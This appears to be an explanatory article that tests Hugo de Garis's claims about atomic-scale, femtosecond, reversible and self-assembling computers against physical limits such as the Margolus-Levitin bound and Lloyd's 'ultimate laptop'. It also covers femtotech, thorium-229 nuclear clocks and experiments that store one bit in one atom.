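# The physical feasibility of atomic-scale, femtosecond, reversible and self-assembling computers

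## The argument for computers trillions of times more capable than a brain

Every computer stores and processes information by changing the state of matter, such as the electric charge on a speck of silicon. The laws of physics therefore limit how small and fast a computer can be and how little heat it can give off, and today's machines are far from those limits. Since the 1980s, some scientists and engineers have argued that future hardware will close much of the gap. They expect memories that store one bit per atom, switches that change state in a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), circuits that compute without giving off heat, and machines that assemble themselves from loose molecules. Some of them conclude that such a computer could be at least 10²⁰ times more capable than a human brain.

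Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist trained in theoretical physics, gave the argument its fullest form in a long chapter on hardware in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005. At the time he led the Brain Builder Group at Utah State University, where he worked on what he called artificial brains, large electronic neural networks whose wiring he produced by simulated evolution instead of designing it by hand. His machine cost $500,000 and could evolve a circuit of about 1,000 artificial neurons in a few seconds. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) planned to combine some 64,000 such circuits into a brain of 75 million neurons that would control a robot kitten. De Garis had once promised a billion neurons by 2001, and in the draft he admits that he still has no artificial brain to show people.

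De Garis wanted his numbers to prove that a political crisis is coming. He calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He predicts that humanity will split this century between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate them, and that a war between the two groups will kill billions. He wrote the hardware chapter to persuade readers who kept telling him that this sounded like science fiction. His political case hardly needs the largest figures, since a machine a thousand times more capable than a person would start the same conflict. Yet in his 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, he announces a section that "proves" the figures.

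### From Moore's law to an asteroid

The argument starts with the bit, the unit of information, which is either 0 or 1. A computer works on bits with logic gates, small circuits that turn input bits into output bits by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. Chip makers build gates from transistors, and in 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year or two. De Garis extended this trend, known as Moore's law, and estimated that a single atom would hold a bit by about 2020. An atom in its ordinary state would count as 0, and an atom with an electron raised to a higher energy would count as 1. No manufacturer has reached that density.

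De Garis bases his count of bits on Avogadro's number, 6.02 x 10^23, which is the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. He rounds it up to 10^24, a trillion trillion, and uses that as the number of atoms in any human-scale object, such as an apple. A real apple has perhaps twenty times as many, so his estimate is low. He calls a hand-sized object with a bit on every atom an "Avogadro machine". In the 2008 paper, he also assumes that each atom switches in a femtosecond (10^-15 second), and says the whole object would make roughly 10^40 switches a second. But 10^24 atoms that each switch 10^15 times a second make 10^39 switches a second.

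Engineers make chips flat so that they can shed heat, but an Avogadro machine would be a solid block. Its circuits would give off heat in proportion to the block's volume, while the heat could leave only through the surface. A block twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so each square centimetre has to pass twice as much heat, and a big enough block melts. Asked about this problem in Nason's (2007) interview *Hugo de Garis*, de Garis called the remedy, reversible computing, the "foundation stone" of the artilects.

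In the 1960s, the physicist Rolf Landauer traced the unavoidable part of a computer's heat to the erasure of information. An AND gate erases information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and its outputs determine its inputs. De Garis infers that a computer made only of reversible gates gives off no heat and so can be built in three dimensions, with no limit in principle to its size.

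No one could put 10^24 atoms in place one by one, so de Garis relies on nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, which he expected to be well established by about 2020. He considers molecular robots that pass parts along conveyor belts, but he prefers a process like the growth of an embryo. Engineers would breed strings of artificial DNA until they produced useful molecular parts. The parts would then bump into one another at random and lock together where their shapes match, as the pieces of a virus do.

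De Garis argues that once heat and construction no longer limit a computer's size, it could be as large as an asteroid. He estimates that one asteroid contains 10^40 atoms and could therefore hold 10^40 bits. That many atoms of ordinary rock would make a body about six kilometres across, which is small for an asteroid. Because atom-sized parts obey quantum mechanics, he proposes making the asteroid a quantum computer too, which he says would increase its power exponentially. He is more cautious about this last step. Researchers in 2001 could control about seven quantum bits, and he calls it "still debatable" whether anyone will ever reach numbers like 10^40.

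### The sum in brains

De Garis then measures the asteroid in human brains. He gives a brain 10^10 neurons and allows 10^12 bits to simulate each one accurately, which he thinks may be overkill:

10^10 neurons x 10^12 bits = 10^22 bits for one brain

10^40 bits ÷ 10^22 bits = 10^18 brains in one asteroid

Elsewhere he compares speeds instead of memories. He assumes that a brain has 10^11 neurons, ten times as many as in his memory comparison, each with 10^4 connections that carry at most 10 bits a second, and calculates a total of 10^16 bits a second. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, compares that figure with the speed of an asteroid computer a thousand times faster than the one in his 2008 paper.

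| Text | What he compares | Asteroid | One brain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Garis, 2001 draft | bits stored | 10^40 | 10^22 | 10^18 |
| de Garis, 2001 essay | bit switches per second | 10^55 | 10^16 | 10^39 |
| de Garis, 2008 paper | bit switches per second | 10^52 | 10^16 | 10^36 |

At one switch per femtosecond, the essay's speed would require 10^40 atoms and the paper's would require 10^37. He does not explain the change, but it hardly matters to his case. Almost any error in the estimate of the brain would also still leave an enormous result. His estimate of 10^22 bits for the brain is cautious, because a lower one would make the asteroid equivalent to more brains. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, lists estimates of the brain's storage from about 10^9 to about 2 x 10^18 bits.

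The estimate is much more vulnerable to wrong assumptions about the machine than about the brain. If a bit takes a hundred atoms instead of one, the asteroid still matches 10^16 brains. But if the circuits give off heat, most of the interior may have to stay idle, and if nobody can assemble the computer, it has no capacity at all. People had raised doubts about the heat before de Garis wrote. On a mailing list in June 1998, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, proposed reversible logic as the way to overcome the heat of atom-sized components. Michael Nielsen, a physicist then at the University of New Mexico, replied that he thought this unlikely to work, because the reversible designs he knew of had higher fundamental error rates.

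Memory equal to that of 10^18 brains would have room for a very large population of minds, which is different from one mind 10^18 times as clever as a person. De Garis partly concedes this in his essay, writing that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", though he counts them as prerequisites and trusts that neuroscience, equipped with molecular tools, will supply the missing design.

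### Other forecasts from similar hardware

Other writers, some of them before de Garis, also used the possibilities of atomic-scale technology to argue for machines with far greater mental abilities than people. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, co-wrote a book whose opening chapter, *Looking Forward*, is on the Foresight Institute's website. It describes an imaginary automated factory a million times smaller than an ordinary one and a million times faster. *Brain limits*, an essay on the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's website, forecasts that a desktop computer with 10^25 gate operations a second and suitable software would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people.

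The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that the 10^56 atoms of the solar system could hold 10^30 cities of a million minds each, assuming 100 atoms per bit and less than 10^15 bits per brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a reply to his critics reproduced on the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, expects machine intelligence to become "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than biological intelligence. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, sketched a computer larger than the Earth with up to 10^47 bits of storage. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the maximum computing speed of one kilogram of matter, which is more than 10^50 operations a second. He made no such forecast himself, but forecasters cite his limit as a measure of how much more powerful computers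 could become.

The number of people who arrived at astronomical figures adds less support than it seems to, because most of them made the same calculation and borrowed from one another. They divided a count of atoms by an estimate of the brain's capacity, which always gives a huge result because Avogadro's number is so large. Sandberg, for example, takes from Drexler the estimate that a molecular memory would need about 10 atoms per bit, including the devices that read it.

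### Units of length, time and energy

"Nano" means a billionth (10^-9), and a nanometre is the size of a small molecule or of a few atoms in a row. "Femto" means a millionth of a billionth (10^-15), and writers confusingly apply it to both time and length. Light travels 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, while a femtometre is about the size of a proton. De Garis's "femtotech" refers to the length and means machinery built inside atomic nuclei or made out of them, which a computer can do without and still switch in femtoseconds.

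Physicists who work with single atoms measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a difference of one volt, or 1.6 x 10^-19 joule. The chemical bonds that hold a solid together have energies of a few electronvolts each. The figure Sandberg uses for diamond comes to about 3.7 eV.

Atoms at any temperature above absolute zero also jostle one another. The typical energy of this random motion is the thermal energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 eV. Much of the difficulty with very small devices comes from the ratio between the energy that holds a device in its state and kT. Suppose an energy barrier of height E separates a bit's 0 from its 1. The chance that a random jolt carries the bit over the barrier is roughly e^(-E/kT), where e is about 2.72. At room temperature,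 about one jolt in fifty crosses a barrier of 0.1 eV, while fewer than one in 10^16 crosses a barrier of 1 eV. Jolts in a solid come trillions of times a second, so a modest change in the barrier can make the difference between a useless memory and a good one.

### Three grades of feasibility

People who call a technology "possible" can mean very different things by it, and three grades keep the meanings apart.

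A device is *allowed by physics* if no known law forbids it. Unscrambling an egg is allowed in this sense, since no law prevents someone with enough energy and time from moving the molecules back into a yolk and a white, but nobody knows how to do it. A device is *shown in the laboratory* if someone has made a working instance and measured it, even once and at great expense. Pedal-powered flight is at about this stage. A cyclist pedalled an aircraft across the English Channel in 1979, but pedalled aircraft have not become a practical way to travel. A device is *built at scale* if manufacturers can make it in useful numbers, like the memory in a phone. A phone with 128 gigabytes holds about 10^12 bits, the number de Garis allots to a single neuron.

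De Garis moves from the lowest grade to the highest in one step. He writes that when theory gives no reason to think a machine impossible, this "usually means" that science will eventually find a way to build it. He offers no count of cases to support "usually", and a fair count would be hard to make because people remember the inventions that arrived. Sandberg's designs are bigger than de Garis's, but he claims less for them. He concludes that known physics allows such machines but that "whether these may be built in practice is of course unknown", although he thinks many of them are within reach of an advanced civilisation.

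The grades differ because a finished object must be both allowed by the laws of physics and possible to build. Each construction step has to work with the tools that exist at that point, and errors accumulate. A process that misplaced one atom in a billion would still leave 10^15 atoms out of place in a single Avogadro machine, and the design would have to work despite them.

Properties that physics allows separately may also conflict when combined. De Garis, Batty and Ce (2005) encountered such a conflict in *Femtocomputing*. If atoms switch in femtoseconds, a signal can cross only about 300 molecules before the atoms switch again. An ordinary computer, which fetches its instructions from a central memory, could not work at that speed, because the processor would change state before the instruction arrived. They proposed spreading both the instructions and the means of executing them throughout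 the material, but called their ideas for doing so tentative.

De Garis supports self-assembly with an existing example, which is far stronger evidence than the absence of a physical law forbidding it. A pregnant woman's body rearranges the molecules of her food into a baby with a working brain, so nature can assemble an intelligent object from molecules, and engineers may learn to do the same. But the example supports only self-assembly. A brain gives off about 20 watts of heat, uses vast numbers of atoms to store each bit and signals in thousandths of a second, so it is not evidence that computers could store bits on single atoms, switch in femtoseconds or compute without heat.

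## The limits physics sets on any computer, and proposals to compute with nuclear matter

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change, and thermodynamics limits how much information it can hold. These limits apply to every computer, so physicists can calculate a computer's maximum performance without knowing its design. The maximum for a kilogram of matter is far above the performance of even de Garis's Avogadro machine. De Garis later proposed computing with the particles inside atomic nuclei.

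### How energy limits speed

A computer takes a step when it passes from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the step takes at least a time t, where

t ≥ πħ / 2E

Here E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-second. More energy allows faster steps. A switch that flips in a femtosecond needs at least about one electronvolt.

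The proof rests on how quantum systems change. A system with one exact energy stays as it is. A system changes only if it is in a superposition, a combination of states with different energies. Each of these states has a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock, and turns faster for higher energies. At the start all the hands point the same way. As they spread out, the system grows less like its starting state, and it becomes orthogonal to that state when the hands cancel one another. In symbols, if p_n is the probability of the energy E_n, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

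S(t) = Σ p_n e^(-iE_n t/ħ)

and the two states are orthogonal when S = 0. Margolus and Levitin used the fact that cos x is never less than 1 - (2/π)(x + sin x) when x is zero or positive. Putting E_n t/ħ in place of x and adding up over all the energies gives

Re S ≥ 1 - 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When the states are orthogonal both parts are zero, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1, which is the bound.

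Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had derived a similar limit in 1945 from the spread in a system's energy instead of its average. Their limit alone doesn't cap the speed of a system with a small average energy, because the spread can still be enormous if the system has a tiny chance of a very high energy. The newer bound caps the speed of such a system because it depends on the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two limits into one, which some systems reach exactly. A system that shares its probability equally between its lowest energy and one higher level flips back and forth at the maximum rate. But a computer has to pass through a long series of new states, and Margolus and Levitin showed that it can do so only half as fast, at about 3 x 10^33 steps a second for each joule.

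Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, identified the systems that can reach the bound, all of which behave as if they had only two energy levels. Sönnerborn also notes that the bound does not in general hold for a system whose energy levels are changed from outside while it runs. Laser pulses and clock signals do this in real computers, so a fair calculation has to include the equipment that produces them. Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, extended the bound from a system's state to the average reading an instrument takes from it. For small changes in the reading, the minimum product of energy and time shrinks with the square of the change, so half the change needs only a quarter as much, though a complete flip from 0 to 1 still needs the full amount.

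### How entropy limits memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. Ten two-position switches, for example, have 1,024 states and store ten bits. Physicists define the entropy of such a system as k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant. An object can therefore store at most S / (k ln 2) bits, where S is the largest entropy it could have with its energy and volume.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit that depends only on an object's radius R and energy E. The object can hold at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre ball, this is about 10^42 bits, but only a black hole reaches the limit. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) finds that some exotic forms of quantum communication can violate the bound.

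### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the limits on speed and memory to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". By Einstein's formula E = mc^2, a kilogram of mass is equivalent to 9.0 x 10^16 joules, roughly the energy of a 20-megaton bomb. If all of it goes into computing, the maximum speed is

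2E/πħ = 5.4 x 10^50 operations a second

Dividing the energy among more logic gates does not change the total rate of operations, because each gate then runs more slowly. Lloyd used the rate for flipping between two states, so operations that run through many states would go half as fast.

To find the memory limit, he calculated the maximum entropy that 9.0 x 10^16 joules can have in a litre. He treated the contents as light in thermal equilibrium, which would have a temperature of about 600 million kelvin and could store 2 x 10^31 bits. Having ten thousand times as many kinds of particles would raise this capacity only tenfold. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second, or some ten billion times while light crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to go on in parallel, in places too far apart to exchange results at every step.

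Lloyd also worked out figures for less and more extreme machines of the same mass.

| One kilogram in the form of | Bits | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| a laptop in 2000 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 |
| the ultimate laptop | 2 x 10^31 | 5.4 x 10^50 |
| a black hole | 4 x 10^16 | 5.4 x 10^50 |

The ordinary-matter computer closely resembles de Garis's Avogadro machine but has ten times as many bits. They flip at the same rate, 10^15 times a second, which Lloyd derives from the strength of the electric and magnetic forces between electrons and nuclei. He also found a problem that de Garis does not discuss, which is that a machine reading its bits one after another, at 10^12 a second, would need thousands of years to go through a memory of 10^23 bits. The black-hole computer would be far smaller than a proton and would evaporate in about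 10^-19 second, and Lloyd leaves open whether anyone could program it.

### What the laptop assumes

An ordinary laptop has the same 9.0 x 10^16 joules, but nearly all of that energy is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. Nuclear fusion converts less than one per cent of its fuel's mass into energy. To convert the rest, the ultimate laptop would have to destroy its own protons and neutrons, and nobody has observed matter doing this without antimatter. Lloyd sets aside the conservation law that forbids this because black holes might violate that law.

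If the conversion succeeded, the machine could have no solid parts such as wires, switches or a case, because atoms cannot survive at 600 million kelvin. The radiation would push outwards with about a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun. Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to "a little piece of the Big Bang" and writes that packaging alone makes the limit unlikely to be reached. The operator would also need complete control over the radiation, with every part of it in a known state, even though it would look like random heat from outside.

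A computer that corrects its errors has to erase the information about what went wrong, which gives off heat. The ultimate laptop could lose that heat only through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, about 4 x 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's output, and the machine would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that a real computer would have to run more slowly than the limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) adds that, however rare the errors are, a computation twice as long uses up twice as many fresh bits to correct them.

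The term "operation" is also broad, covering any change to a distinguishable state, whether or not the change is a step in a useful calculation. Lloyd calculates that two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10^4 operations on 10^4 bits in 10^-25 second. But nobody chose the program, and the collision computes only its own outcome. Lloyd argues that most physical systems can carry out any computation if someone can control how their parts interact. He acknowledges that such control is not currently practical for systems that release the energy in their mass, and calls computing under those conditions an open question.

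He nevertheless had a reason to take the speed limit seriously. The small quantum computers of the 1990s already flipped their bits as fast as the bound allows for the energy of the interaction that flipped them, and they were slow because that energy was tiny. Ordinary chips are much further from the bound. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joule per operation. With that much energy, the bound would allow about 6 x 10^17 flips a second, roughly a hundred million times a processor's clock rate, though it doesn't show how to reach that speed.

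So Lloyd's figures are poor evidence for a forecast. He writes that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". Computers that doubled in speed every two years would take about 250 years to match the ultimate laptop, and he thinks the doubling is highly unlikely to last. Frank (2005), in *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, likewise calls the laptop a "hypothetical limiting scenario".

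### Whether energy alone limits computing

The number 5.4 x 10^50 may also be too low to be a true maximum. Lloyd assumed that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state, but Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum computer that avoids this.

Jordan's computer tracks its position in a program with a row of quantum bits, one for each step. Normally, a single 1 in the row would mark the current step. Jordan spreads the 1 into a wave that covers as many steps as the program has gates, and the gates act as the wave travels along the row. He adds long stretches of idle steps at both ends so that the wave starts before the first gate and finishes after the last. The machine then passes through only about three orthogonal states, however many gates the program has. The time at which each gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates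 still act in the right order.

The ratio of computing speed to energy can therefore grow without limit as the program gets longer. Jordan does not conclude that a computer could be infinitely fast. His basic design needs about as many extra quantum bits as there are gates, and nobody knows whether it could work in the presence of noise. If the forces between its parts have a fixed strength, the design reduces the energy needed for a given speed but does not raise the speed indefinitely. He argues that a speed limit has to take other facts into account, such as how densely engineers can pack bits and how fast signals travel. For example, if the bits are atoms a quarter of a nanometre apart, light takes nearly 10^-18 second to pass between neighbours, and a gate acting on both cannot be faster than that. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts his point that energy alone does not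 determine how fast a computer can run.

Jordan's result means that Lloyd's number does not limit every possible computer, but the number still limits how many orthogonal states a kilogram of matter can pass through each second. Every conventional computer works by passing through such states, so any claim of a higher speed for a conventional design is mistaken.

### De Garis's femtotech

Lloyd said in Science News' *Going to digital extremes* that his speed limit would apply to any technology, from vacuum tubes to quarks and gluons. Quarks make up protons and neutrons, and gluons carry the force that holds them together. A decade later, de Garis proposed in *Femtotech* to build computers from quarks and gluons.

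An atom is about 10^-10 metre across, and the next smallest object is its nucleus, which de Garis puts at 10^-15 metre, or one femtometre. There is nothing in between to build with, so he goes straight to the nucleus. Engineers can construct any logic gate from NOT, AND and OR gates, so he searched textbooks on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, for events that match these three. A particle that can be in two states can represent a bit, and an interaction that changes those states by the right rule can represent a gate. He reports that he found matches quickly and calls them "low hanging fruit".

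The website Centauri Dreams summarises his estimate of the gain over nanotechnology. Parts a million times smaller in each of three dimensions would fit into a given space in numbers 10^18 times as great. Signals between them would have a million times less distance to cover, so the parts could work a million times faster:

10^18 x 10^6 = 10^24

De Garis concludes that femtotech would outperform nanotech by a factor of a trillion trillion. He later suggested that the oldest civilisations in the universe have therefore shrunk themselves and may live inside volumes the size of a proton.

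The factor depends on the size of the parts used for comparison. The calculation compares femtometre parts with nanometre parts, but de Garis's own hardware argument already assumes a bit on every atom, and by his figures an atom is only 10^5 times as wide as a nucleus. Starting from atoms, the same calculation gives 10^15 x 10^5, or 10^20.

A more serious problem is that the calculation compares equal volumes and ignores mass. A kilogram of matter contains about 6 x 10^26 protons and neutrons, however dense it is, which is only about 60 times the number of nuclei in Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer. If femtotech multiplied that computer's speed by 10^24, a kilogram would perform 10^64 operations a second, ten trillion times Lloyd's maximum. A litre of nuclear matter could reach that speed without exceeding the limit, but it would have a mass of some 270 billion tonnes. For a given mass,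 the limit allows an improvement of about 5 x 10^10 over ordinary matter, which is enormous but much less than de Garis claims.

### The energy of small spaces

Confining a particle to a smaller space raises its energy. By the uncertainty principle, a particle confined to a length r has a typical momentum of about ħ/r. For a light, fast particle such as a quark, the corresponding energy is

E ≈ ħc/r

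which for one femtometre is about 200 million electronvolts (MeV). A whole proton is heavier and slower and needs about 20 MeV. The same principle sets the scale of chemistry, where an electron confined to the width of an atom has an energy of a few electronvolts. A computer made of quarks would therefore work with energies roughly a hundred million times those of chemical bonds.

The Margolus-Levitin bound allows faster switching at higher energy, with a step taking as little as about 5 x 10^-24 second at 200 MeV. But a proton or neutron is held in a nucleus by only about 8 MeV, and about 140 MeV is enough to create a new particle called a pion. A gate that leaked even a modest part of its energy could break up a neighboring nucleus or fill the machine with stray particles. Each collision in Lloyd's example produces thousands of pions.

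A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article similarly argued that nuclear processes are so energetic that a femtotech civilisation would think very fast but consume huge amounts of energy and radiate enormous amounts of waste heat. On this view, a society that cared about operations per joule would not choose such a technology. De Garis could answer that reversible computing is supposed to recover the energy a gate uses. But to give off no more than the thermal energy kT at room temperature, a 200 MeV gate would have to recover all but about one part in ten billion of that energy.

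Nuclear matter is also hard to build with. Atoms are good building materials because they form bonds in particular directions, and chemists can join them into millions of stable molecules with different shapes. Protons and neutrons instead clump into compact drops. Larger drops are less stable because the protons repel one another, and the heaviest nuclei that physicists have made contain only about 300 particles and soon fall apart. Neutron stars contain nuclear matter in bulk, but their gravity holds it together, so a piece removed from the star would burst. Some physicists have suggested that strangelets, which are lumps containing a third type of quark, could be stable at any size. No experiment has found one, and a stable lump would still have to be made into a circuit.

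Designers would have trouble predicting how a nuclear structure would behave even if a suitable material existed. Derevianko, Elwell and Hudson (2026) explain in *Colloquium*, a review of nuclear clocks, that physicists cannot yet calculate the properties of a heavy nucleus directly from quantum chromodynamics. Physicists instead use simplified models that treat the nucleus as a deformable drop or treat its particles as occupying separate orbits.

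De Garis's matches between gates and particle events do not address these difficulties. A match shows that an event has the right logical form, but a computer also needs a way to set the inputs, keep the output and pass it to the next gate, billions of times in succession. No one has yet described a stable object that could do this, so there is no definite machine to check against the laws of physics, and femtotech has not reached even the lowest grade of feasibility.

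### Laser control of the thorium nucleus

Physicists can already switch one kind of nucleus between two states with a laser. Many nuclei have isomers, excited states that last unusually long. Derevianko and colleagues count nearly 2,000 that survive for more than 100 nanoseconds, and the longest-lived last over 10^17 years. An isomer and the nucleus's lowest state could in principle serve as the 1 and 0 of a bit. But switching a nucleus normally takes thousands or millions of electronvolts, far more than a photon from a tabletop laser carries.

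Thorium-229 is an exception, with an isomer only about 8.4 eV above its lowest state. The two states differ in how one neutron moves inside a nucleus shaped slightly like a rugby ball. Moving between them changes the energies from the strong nuclear force and electric repulsion by large amounts, but the changes almost exactly cancel. This cancellation is a coincidence that physicists do not know how to reproduce in other nuclei. According to *Probing the electroweak structure of nuclei with rare atoms and molecules* (2026), no other nucleus has a confirmed transition below 50 eV. Scandium-45, another candidate for a nuclear clock, needs 12,400 eV, and researchers had to use an X-ray laser to excite it.

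The small gap made the isomer very hard to find. L. A. Kroger and C. W. Reich inferred its existence in 1976 from the gamma rays of other transitions, using an instrument that could not separate energies less than about 450 eV apart. In 1997 a group reported seeing the isomer's light, but other laboratories soon traced the glow to air excited by the radioactive sample. Experiments proved the isomer's existence in 2016, and in 2024 researchers first excited it with a laser, in thorium nuclei embedded in a transparent crystal.

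Later in 2024, physicists measured the frequency of the transition to about one part in 10^12. In 2025, a collaboration between the University of California, Los Angeles and two German universities excited thorium on a steel surface. The excited nuclei ejected electrons, which the team detected instead of light, so the experiment did not need a transparent crystal and used a thousandth as much thorium.

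In June 2026, Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues reported the first stand-alone nuclear clock in *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*. They shine an ultraviolet laser through a millimetre-sized crystal at room temperature. When the laser is at the right frequency, thorium nuclei in the crystal absorb a little under one per cent of its light. A detector measures the absorption, and a control system uses the result to correct the laser whenever it drifts. The clock ran for a day without intervention, and its frequency stayed steady to a few parts in 10^14. Between runs on different days, the frequency varied by about five parts in 10^13, probably because the beam passed through different parts of the crystal, where strain shifts the frequency. The team has used the clock to search for dark matter.

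These experiments show that people can control the inside of a nucleus, but they succeed because thorium lacks the properties that femtotech needs. Its transition energy of 8.4 eV is close to that of a chemical bond, so by the Margolus-Levitin bound a thorium bit would take at least about a tenth of a femtosecond to flip, roughly the limit for an electron with the same energy. The clock is far slower than that, because the isomer lasts about ten minutes in the crystal and the laser keeps only a small fraction of the nuclei excited. Each nucleus still takes up the space of a whole atom, so the bits would be no denser than in an Avogadro machine. The laser's wavelength, 148 nanometres, is about ten million times the width of the nucleus, so the beam acts on a great many nuclei at once and cannot target a single one. The clock also does not use one thorium nucleus to switch another, as a logic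 gate would have to.

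## Storing one bit in one atom

De Garis's hardware argument starts from a memory with one bit on every atom. Researchers have since stored bits in the position, magnetism or electron arrangement of single atoms, mostly on very cold surfaces in a vacuum. None of these memories works the way he proposed, and all need many atoms besides the one that holds the bit.

### Why an excited atom makes a poor memory

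De Garis would store each 1 as an excited atom, in which an electron has been raised to a higher energy level. But the electron normally drops back within nanoseconds and gives off the extra energy as light, so every 1 soon becomes a 0. A computer could keep rewriting the 1s, as it does with DRAM, its ordinary working memory, but it would have to do so hundreds of millions of times a second, compared with about sixteen for DRAM.

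Some excited states last much longer. Atomic clocks use atoms that can stay excited for seconds or even minutes, but the clocks keep those atoms well apart. In a solid, an excited atom can transfer its energy to an identical neighbour, so the stored 1 would move from atom to atom through the block.

The stored energy would also be dangerous. If half the atoms in an Avogadro machine were excited by 2 eV each, they would hold about 160,000 joules. A machine made of carbon atoms would have a mass of 20 grams, so it would store about twice the energy of the same mass of TNT.

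A cobalt atom on a crystal of black phosphorus is the closest anyone has come to making de Garis's bit. Its outer electrons have two stable arrangements, which experimenters can switch between and read electrically. In *Gating orbital memory with an atomic donor*, Knol and Kiraly (2021) studied how a nearby charged copper atom affects which arrangement the cobalt atom tends to take. A dense memory would have to cope with such effects, because every bit would have charged neighbours.

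### The barrier between 0 and 1

A memory needs two states that both last, with an energy barrier between them. Because each thermal jolt has a small chance of carrying the bit over a barrier of height E, the bit lasts for an average time τ, the retention time:

τ = t₀ e^(E/kT)

Here t₀ is roughly the time between jolts, which is about 10^-9 second for a magnetic bit and about 10^-13 second for an atom vibrating in a crystal.

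Suppose a magnetic bit has to last ten years, or 3.2 x 10^8 seconds. Then e^(E/kT) must be 3.2 x 10^17, so the barrier must be about 40 kT, or 1 eV at room temperature. A barrier half as high would hold the bit for only half a second. Cooling the memory has the same effect as raising the barrier, which is why most single-atom experiments run close to absolute zero. But cooling doesn't stop quantum tunnelling, which lets very small systems pass through a barrier without climbing it.

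A large memory also needs bits that last longer than ten years on average, since otherwise most of them would flip at least once in that time. To expect no more than one flip in ten years among 10^24 bits, the barrier would have to be about 55 kT higher, for a total of about 2.5 eV, which approaches the strength of the bonds that hold a solid together. Error correction would allow a lower barrier, but it takes extra bits and the computer has to keep checking them.

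A high barrier also makes the bit harder to write. *A quantum pathway to overcome the trilemma of magnetic data storage* (Forrester, Patthey and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-way conflict between reading a magnetic bit, writing it and keeping it stable. Halving the size of the bit doubles the magnetic field needed to write it. The newest hard disks avoid this problem by heating each spot as they write it. According to *Demonstrating magnetic memory in iron-rhodium structures using a quantum diamond microscope* (2026), the spot has to reach about 750 kelvin, or nearly 480 °C.

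### Bits stored in the positions of atoms

Most single-atom memories depend on the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface. A small voltage makes electrons tunnel across the gap, and the current depends so steeply on distance that it reveals individual atoms. The tip can also move atoms if the pulse is stronger or the tip is closer.

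*Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*, published by Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues in 2002, described one-atom bits at room temperature. The team put a thin layer of gold on silicon, and the surface rearranged itself into tracks five atom rows wide. Extra silicon atoms sit at regular sites along the tracks, and an occupied site counts as 1. The team used silicon vapour to fill about 90 per cent of the sites, then wrote 0s by removing atoms with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. They calculated the energy barrier to an atom's jumping as 1.2 eV, based on how often such atoms jump at about 200 °C. That barrier is high enough to keep an atom in place for two or three years at room temperature. The tip read about 120 bits a second, but the team judged the writing "too slow and error prone to be practical".

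*A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger memory made by a group at Delft University of Technology. The group covered a copper crystal with a square grid of chlorine atoms, leaving some sites empty. The tip can slide a chlorine atom into the gap beside it. Each bit is one atom and one gap, and their order determines whether it is 0 or 1. The memory had 8,128 bits, and the group used it to store part of a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman discussed writing on the scale of atoms. Even with 12 per cent of its blocks unusable, it held 502 terabits per square inch, about a thousand times the density of hard disks at the time.

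The Delft memory took about a minute to read 64 bits and two minutes to rewrite them. It also had to stay cold, because the barrier is only about 0.3 eV. The gaps stayed in place for at least 44 hours at 77.5 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, the retention formula predicts that they would stay in place for about two nanoseconds, no longer than an ordinary excited atom stays excited.

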